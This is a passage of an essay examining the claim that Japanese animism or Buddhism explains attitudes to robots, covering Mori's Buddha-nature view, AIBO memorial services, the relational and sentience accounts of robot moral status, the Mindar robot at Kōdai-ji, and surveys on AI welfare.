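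Modern surveys do not show that the Japanese feel especially close to nature either. In a 2015 survey, Koreans tended to see nature as a partner in coexistence, the Chinese saw it as a resource, and the Japanese and Americans saw it as scenery. Kureha reports in slides for a 2022 symposium that more than 70% of people in each of Japan, Britain and Ireland agreed that humans, animals and plants are all fellows.

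This is a strong argument against inherited friendliness, but a much weaker one against inherited belief in souls. People who hold rites for whales out of fear presumably believe there is a spirit to fear. By Kureha's own distinction, the whale rites could be evidence of an old animism that was never especially friendly. Kureha accepts that the tendency to attribute souls to objects may be real, and says nobody yet knows how it formed.

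Gygi doubts that any such continuous belief existed. Very little is known about early Shinto, and he traces its image as an ancient, egalitarian religion of nature to a group of Japanese intellectuals from the 1970s to the 1990s. He proposes that things in Japan come to seem alive through practices. For example, makers of a statue of a dead abbot might mix his ashes into the lacquer, and priests bring a Buddhist statue to life with an "eye-opening" ceremony. Worshippers still do not expect the statue to move. In a story set in 1082, a statue of the Buddha Amida stepped down from its altar to join the priest Eikan in his walking prayer, and Eikan stopped in astonishment.

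The story does not fully support Gygi's argument, because a person can believe that a statue has a spirit without expecting it to walk. His evidence from factories is better. Companies stopped holding blessing ceremonies for new robots as robots became more common. We would expect this if the ceremonies were a way to mark something new and strange, but not if they expressed a belief that kami are in everything.

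Gygi also draws on the anthropologist Akinori Kubo, who did fieldwork among AIBO owners. At one meeting an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, looked around and pushed its head through. An engineer would have blamed a sensor, but the owner blamed the dog's reckless personality. Kubo argues that the robot seemed to have a personality because of what it did among people and furniture, not because of a "Japanese culture" that sees everything as alive. Drivers in the West also feel that a car has broken down out of spite.

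But if the reaction is so widespread, it cannot explain why Japanese students are more willing to say that objects have souls. Religion might still help explain the difference, since several of the practices Gygi discusses are Buddhist rites. People could pick up a habit of treating things as animate from these rites, even if nobody holds a doctrine about it.

### Funerals for robot dogs

Memorial services for AIBOs seem to be what the thesis predicts. White and Katsuno's *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* describes a 2018 service at a rural temple, where the priest Ōi Bungen chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the spirits of 109 AIBOs and release them from their bodies. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra.

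The service also solved a practical problem. Sony discontinued AIBO in 2006 and stopped repairing the older models, so a former employee, Norimatsu Nobuyuki, set up a company that repairs them with parts from dead ones, which it calls "organ donors". Some owners found it hard to part with their dogs, so Norimatsu asked Ōi to help. The company's staff outnumber the owners at the services, and afterwards the staff pack the robots into boxes and send them to the service centre.

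Ōi had precedents, since services for worn-out sewing needles go back at least to the Edo period. But he wrote his own prayer, in which he discusses Norbert Wiener's cybernetics and says that animate and inanimate things do not differ. His teachers had taught him that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have the Buddha-nature, but he told White and Katsuno that he had not understood this until AIBO made him feel it. Mori said something similar about the students at Robocon, who he thought had come to the Buddhist path through their robots. Both accounts reverse the order proposed by the techno-animism thesis, in which the doctrine leads people to accept machines.

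Sony had tried to produce such feelings. Its engineers wanted AIBO to have a "sense of life", so they gave it four stages of development from infancy to adulthood, and owners added death as a fifth. White and Katsuno conclude that people learn to feel that a machine is alive through play, design and marketing, and that they can feel this without a settled belief. A technology consultant named Matsunaga similarly explained the spirit in everyday possessions by saying "it's because I want to think so".

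These people are enthusiasts, and White and Katsuno call the scene marginal, so their fieldwork cannot show how common the feeling is. Ōi would also reject part of their account. His prayer expresses the techno-animism thesis by describing the sense that all things are connected as "particular to Japanese" and able to save civilisation.

### Is it an advantage?

The most plausible benefit is that people who feel at ease with machines will accept them sooner. In *Philosophy*, a press release from LMU, his university in Munich, Karpus guesses that if the Japanese treat robots with the same respect as humans, driverless taxis might catch on in Tokyo long before they do in Berlin, London or New York.

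History offers only doubtful support for the religious explanation. Japanese factories took on robots in the 1980s with little protest, and some writers credit the workers' habit of giving the machines names. Kureha points to lifetime employment as another possible reason, and MacDorman and colleagues note that Japanese companies retrained workers whom robots replaced, while American companies more often dismissed them. Workers who will keep their jobs have little reason to fear robots, whether or not they believe robots have souls. If job security was the real cause, Japan can expect more resistance now that fewer people have it.

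Some also hope that people who see life in robots will not damage them. Nomura's study of children is evidence against this. Kureha adds that the same tendency can make people easier to exploit, for example if a manufacturer tells owners that their robot needs something expensive. He thinks treating robots like animals is usually harmless, but sees no reason to praise it as a national virtue.

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson thinks the praise does more serious harm. In her 2017 book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, as Kureha reports, she argues from interviews that Japanese roboticists who give their robots a gender tend to copy conventional gender roles without noticing. When she brought up women's work, they often cut her off, calling the topic a Western way of thinking. She also argues that the policy of bringing familiar robots into society goes together with a refusal to accept immigrants.

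Gygi connects this to care for the elderly. Prime Minister Shinzō Abe's government pledged 2.39 billion yen, roughly $21 million, to develop nursing robots, which if they worked would replace nurses who come mainly from the Philippines. The sum is small for a national policy, so it is weak evidence that robots were ever a serious substitute for immigration. Still, if people think of a robot as Japanese and of a Filipino nurse as foreign, a friendly attitude to machines is not evidence of openness to outsiders. Gygi also faults Robertson for supporting the thesis in earlier articles, where she called robots "living things within the Shinto universe", though Robertson's criticism of the politics does not depend on that claim.

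Techno-Orientalism is the portrayal of Asian societies as exotic because of their supposed affinity with technology. Gygi observes that Western commentators in the 1980s used the industrial robot to portray the Japanese as rule-bound and mechanical, and thirty years later used the humanoid robot to portray them as friendly animists. The later portrayal is kinder, but it still treats a whole population as a single type.

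Roboticists in Japan also helped to create the picture. In a 2015 book summarised by Kureha, Kubo uses an interview with the engineer Eiji Nakano and Mori's writings to argue that postwar roboticists drew on animist images that people regarded as Japanese tradition. Šabanović, in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, describes an example from the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, which displayed about a hundred robots. Mechanical dolls from the Edo period stood at the entrance to the Robot Pavilion, presented as the robots' ancestors. But the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity before they resurfaced in the 1960s as an answer to people who said that Japan's technology came from elsewhere.

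Kubo's argument only partly fits Mori. It fits his newspaper remarks about chopsticks and squeaking hinges better than his 1974 book. A person can also draw on a tradition and believe in it, as Mori plainly did.

Defenders of the thesis can reasonably reply that explicit beliefs about souls in objects do differ between countries, as Kureha concedes, and that even a recently invented tradition can shape conduct, as many national customs do. Šabanović herself argues that roboticists change the culture they appeal to, because they build their idea of it into machines that people then live with. A child who grows up hearing that Japanese people are kind to robots may become kind to them. On this view, the Japanese players' guilt at cheating an AI could result from a story that is only a few decades old.

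Anyone who makes this reply has to give up the claim that the attitude has an ancient religious origin, and with it the claim that other countries could not acquire it. The reply also depends on a link between belief and conduct that none of these studies has measured. The surveys asked students about souls without giving them any decisions to make, and the players in Karpus's games decided how to treat an AI but did not say whether they thought it had a soul.

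## Does Mori's view give a reason to treat artificial agents with respect?

Mori's answer is yes, but his reason concerns the person who shows respect more than the machine. The chapter opens with a question from a young man who had read that people must perfect their Buddha-nature and can do this by respecting it in others. Mori counts things among these "others". He says that forgetting the Buddha-nature in wind and water brings typhoons and floods, and that forgetting it in cars and other machines brings a warning "in the form of accidents or pollution".

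Mori thinks people learn this more easily from machines than from each other. When someone does something vile, we doubt that the Buddha can be in them and resent them even more. Robots are simpler, so when one causes trouble, we can easily see that the underlying fault is ours.

Taken literally, the claim about warnings is false, since a careful driver can hit black ice and a well-maintained engine still gives off fumes. The claim works better as advice about paying attention. Mori writes that by driving his car properly he enables it "to play a safe and useful role in life", so respecting a machine seems to mean using it well and taking responsibility for its effects, which many engineers would endorse without being Buddhists.

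His later statements go further. In a 2013 book that Moro quotes, Mori wrote that things are objects to join one's palms before, not to calculate with, and that humans and things are equal. In a 2018 interview he said that both have dignity. This fits his earlier denial that machines are people's slaves. Norbert Wiener did compare machines to slaves, but he did not expect anyone to feel responsible for a machine's welfare. According to Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), Wiener worried in 1960 that a more intelligent slave would be less obedient.

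A being with dignity usually has claims on other people, but Mori's description of robots leaves little for such claims to protect. He thought it uncalled for to give them self-consciousness. In the passage Kimura quotes, he reasons that the line between self and other is vague even in everyday thinking, and that in Buddhism there is ultimately no self. If a robot is already enlightened, a self would only make it worse off.

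Mori worried more about what people do with machines. He thought technology had become too closely tied to greed and recommended a "step back" (*taiho*) into one's own mind before inventing anything new. Kimura gives the example of a boat that moves using only the river's current. This concern also underlies Mori's view that religion must help people control the combined power of humans and machines.

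In 2016 Mori and Hiroko Kamide presented a paper on robot ethics, building on Mori's later doctrine about good and bad, at a workshop in Shanghai. In an interview with Weng, Kamide gave the example of sharp blades, which save lives as scalpels and kill people as daggers. She argued that regulators are wrong to think they can remove the bad from a technology and keep the good, and that roboticists must also work on the mindsets of users. When Weng asked whether to ban lethal robots, she replied that the problem was "not in robotics but in ourselves".

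That is a weak answer, because a school can ban daggers without first improving its pupils' minds, and the ban does not take scalpels away from surgeons. Kamide's account also treats a robot as something people use well or badly, so it does not explain what anyone might owe the robot itself.

### Kicking a robot dog

Suppose a visitor kicks a family's robot dog across the room. The dog still works, so the owners have lost nothing. Has the visitor done anything wrong?

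If moral status comes from sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pleasure and pain, the visitor has wronged the dog only if the kick hurt it. Kureha assumes that existing robots feel no pain, and accepts that people can therefore dispute whether attacking one is "abuse". It is less clear how anyone would find out if robots began to feel pain. Harris describes the philosopher Michael Scriven's 1960 proposal to teach a robot English, teach it not to lie, and ask whether it has feelings. Chatbots have made this test look naive because they learn English from text by people who do have feelings, so a "yes" may be imitation. A company can also train its chatbot to say "no".

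The relational view avoids some of this difficulty by holding that moral status depends on how people relate to a being, and not only on its inner properties. On this view, a robot dog with a name and a place by the sofa has a different moral status from an identical one in a warehouse, and the visitor has kicked something close to a member of the household. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, is the best-known defender of this approach. Harris found Gunkel's name in 73 of 256 publications on AI rights by other authors.

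But the family may tire of the robot dog and put it in a cupboard. It then seems to lose its moral status, although nothing about it has changed. Nobody would accept that a neglected child loses moral status in this way. Gunkel's defenders can reply that the child's feelings count too, but if a robot has no feelings, its status has to come entirely from the relationship.

Mori's reason is closest to one based on the visitor's character. Kant similarly argued that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. Mori adds that the visitor is mistaken to treat the dog as worthless, because it shares the visitor's own Buddha-nature. The kick would therefore be wrong even if it never made the visitor crueller to people.

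Respect for robots still benefits the human rather than the robot. Moro makes this point using the term "moral patient", meaning a being that others can wrong. Mori holds that only humans have delusions to overcome, so respect for robots is part of human religious practice, and the moral patient is the human. Mori's talk of dignity counts against this reading, but in the passages Moro quotes, Mori does not explain what a robot loses when people fail to respect it.

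It is also uncertain whether seeing a robot as more than a thing protects it. In 2015 hitchBOT, a Canadian robot hitchhiking across the United States, turned up in Philadelphia with its head and arms torn off. Nobody knows why. Kate Darling, who works on robot ethics, has suggested that encouraging people to see robots as lifelike might prevent such attacks, but the study of children who mistreated a robot they saw as humanlike casts doubt on this.

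### Gunkel's appeal to Japan

Principles for robotics published by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) describe robots as tools, though very special ones, and hold humans responsible for robots' behaviour. In *Robot Rights* (2018), as Kureha reports, Gunkel objects that this view seems right only within Western culture, and that treating it as universal would be ethnocentric. His counterexample is Japan, where in 2011 the city of Nanto in Toyama gave a family register, the official record of a Japanese family, to Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a seal.

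Jennifer Robertson discussed the same case a year before Gunkel's book and drew a less flattering conclusion. Paro has a family register that lists its Japanese developer as its "father", while foreigners who have lived in Japan for many years cannot have one unless they naturalise. Robertson argues that Japan tends to treat members of the Japanese nation as special, human or robot, whereas Western countries treat humans as special.

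Her point is awkward for the relational view. If social recognition were enough for moral status, Paro would have a kind of moral status that foreign residents of Japan lack. Gunkel could call this unjust, but he would then need a standard other than how people in Japan relate to robots and foreigners.

The register is weak evidence against the British principle. It was one city's gesture, and Nanto presumably did not expect Paro to answer for its own mistakes, so the register does not contradict the claim about human responsibility. A difference between cultures can show that a view is not obvious, but showing that it is wrong takes a further argument. Mori would also reject the idea that robots are merely tools, but his objection would be to the word "merely", because he thinks tools have the Buddha-nature too.

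### Attachment and deception

If people treat robots as more than tools, they may come to expect too much of them. The psychologist Sherry Turkle argues from interviews that people increasingly prefer talking to machines because it is less stressful, and that this leaves them lonelier and less capable of empathy. The ethicist Robert Sparrow objects that making social robots is a form of deception, because they appear to offer affection they do not have. The EPSRC principles require a robot's machine nature to be transparent, partly so that manufacturers cannot exploit their customers' attachment.

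Kureha thinks critics overstate these dangers. He finds too little evidence of serious psychological harm, and cites reports that social robots help people with dementia and autistic children. Many people who act as if a robot had a mind say it has none when asked, so Kureha thinks most of them are playing make-believe, as a theatre audience does, rather than being deceived. He accepts that children and people with dementia may really be deceived, and wants carers to look out for them.

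This is a good reply for robot pets. It works less well for a chatbot that remembers its user and can argue that it has feelings. Few people had used such a chatbot when Kureha published his article in October 2021.

Takuji Okuno, who coined "techno-animism", conceded that a robot pet's love is imagined by its owner, but said that the same is true of a dog's or a cat's. Kureha rejects this because animal behaviour researchers have found ways to investigate animal minds, and Okuno gives no good reason to dismiss their results.

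Mori's kind of respect does not require anyone to believe that a machine loves them. He also has a low opinion of the inner life that people develop through pet robots, which puts him closer to Turkle than to many of the people who cite him.

### If everything has the Buddha-nature

Moro points out that it is hard to find any difference between the attitudes Mori recommends towards robots and towards stones. This matters most when interests conflict. Suppose a hospital's failing generator can power either a patient's ventilator or the server that runs a chatbot. In Mori's view, both the patient and the server have the Buddha-nature, and neither humans nor things rank above the other. He would surely save the patient, but the reason to do so is that the patient will otherwise die and does not want to. That reason does not depend on the Buddha-nature.

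A defender of Mori's view could reply that equal respect does not mean equal treatment. Respect for a patient might mean keeping them alive, and respect for a computer server might mean not wasting it. That is sensible, but what people owe each thing then depends on what it needs or feels, not on its Buddha-nature.

Moro also imagines a world where humans, animals and plants have all died out and only AI is left. He thinks Mori's account would not apply there, since no humans would be left to practise respect. Someone who based moral status on sentience could still ask whether the surviving machines were suffering.

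Moro sees more promise in deep ecology, an environmental philosophy whose founder, Arne Næss, held that non-human life has value apart from its usefulness to people. Næss's idea of life is broad enough to include rivers and landscapes, and the philosopher Migle Laukyte argues that it should therefore include AI. She admits one of his principles fits AI badly. Næss thought humans interfere too much with the non-human world, but nobody can make an AI system without interfering with it.

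### Can a machine suffer?

Borody reads Mori as saying that we owe humanoid robots the same compassion we owe all living beings. Mori's account of suffering makes this difficult, because he traces suffering to desire. In a passage Borody quotes, he compares desire to a bomb, in which one burning desire ignites others around it. By that reasoning, a robot without delusion or craving does not suffer, so it has no suffering for compassion to relieve.

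Borody's complaint that Mori neglects individuality is also relevant here, because compassion is for someone in particular. The problem is worse with software. If a company deletes one of a thousand running copies of a chatbot, nobody can tell whether a being has died without knowing what counts as one being, and the idea that all things are one does not help to settle that.

Buddhist ethics offers other ways to approach the question. Moro explains that harming any sentient being, human or animal, is unwholesome, so the question is whether an AI system could be sentient. In an earlier paper he approached this through the Abhidharma, Buddhist scholastic writings that treat consciousness (*vijñāna*) as the mark of life. He reached no firm answer, but he does not rule out that a computer could acquire a stream of consciousness. If it did, killing AI characters in a video game might be unwholesome.

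Mori's robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low has an appetite, yet Mori later said that robots have none of the afflictions, such as greed and delusion, that trouble humans. Yōichirō Miyake, who writes about AI and Eastern philosophy, agrees that AI starts out free of them, but adds that building an AI character for a game amounts to giving it afflictions. If he is right, a designer could take a robot out of its enlightened state by giving it wants it cannot satisfy, and Mori would have a reason to object. But a low battery can amount to craving only if the robot feels something, so this argument depends on sentience.

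### The robot at Kōdai-ji

In 2019 Kōdai-ji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, enshrined a robot called Mindar as a form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. Mori had no connection with it. Schodt, who saw it preach, describes it in *The Metaphysical Can Opener*. It has realistic skin on its head and hands and bare metal and wires elsewhere, and it reportedly cost the temple nearly a million dollars. For about 25 minutes it explains the Heart Sutra and answers questions from an audience projected on the wall. The sermon is fixed, and Mindar does not respond to the people in the room.

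One of its three scriptwriters, the priest Dōryū Honda, told Schodt that they had struggled to justify using a robot for a priest's job. They decided that the robot should make people think about what humans have and robots lack, and settled on *bonnō*, the greed, hatred and delusion that cause suffering. Mori had drawn the same contrast between humans and robots.

Buddhistdoor Global's *Does Artificial Intelligence Have Buddha-nature?* defends the religious role of the robot Mindar. Christian robots, such as the blessing robot BlessU2 in Wittenberg in 2017, raise difficult questions about God. But on the broad view of Buddha-nature, which Mori shared, the only question is how fully Mindar expresses it. In the Vimalakīrti Sutra, bodhisattvas become food for the hungry and medicine for the sick, so a bodhisattva could presumably also become a robot. If Mindar helps to liberate sentient beings,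 it acts as a bodhisattva, whether or not it is sentient itself.

Mori said much the same of the robots at Robocon. The argument may justify bowing to Mindar, but it gives the robot very little protection, since a bodhisattva who becomes food for the hungry is still eaten. A related conference paper, *Does AI Have Buddha-Nature?*, discusses whether humanoid robots could be conscious, deserve the rights of persons or even be divine. The sutra's example suggests that a thing could be divine and still have no rights.

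### Mori and current writing on AI welfare

Research on AI welfare is about whether AI systems could have interests that matter for their own sake, and what people should do if they might. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) describes the capacity to feel and perceive from a first-person perspective as a key criterion for moral consideration. It introduces the problem through philosophy of mind, psychology and law, without appealing to Mori or Buddhism. It notes that Anthropic has begun to assess welfare concerns, and that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, calls such research "premature, and frankly dangerous".

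A May 2024 survey covered 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The median researcher put the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. For 2100, the figures were 70% and 60%. Respondents also stated how confident people would need to be before giving an AI system at least some moral consideration. The medians were 65% for researchers and 67% for the public, so most did not require certainty. Both groups were divided over whether to protect the welfare of such systems for their own sake.

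Mori would ask for the same respect whether the number was 1% or 70%, so his view cannot help a developer decide when to start worrying about a system's welfare.

Mori has had some influence on AI ethics more broadly. Moro notes that *Ethically Aligned Design*, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2019 as guidance, refers to Mori's view of the Buddha-nature in its discussion of Buddhist ethics. The Japanese ethicist Nobutsugu Kanzaki complains that the document's sections on non-Western traditions rely mostly on English-language sources by Westerners. For research on AI welfare, Moro's question about streams of consciousness may be more useful than Mori's argument, because it concerns the same property that Dreksler and colleagues asked about.
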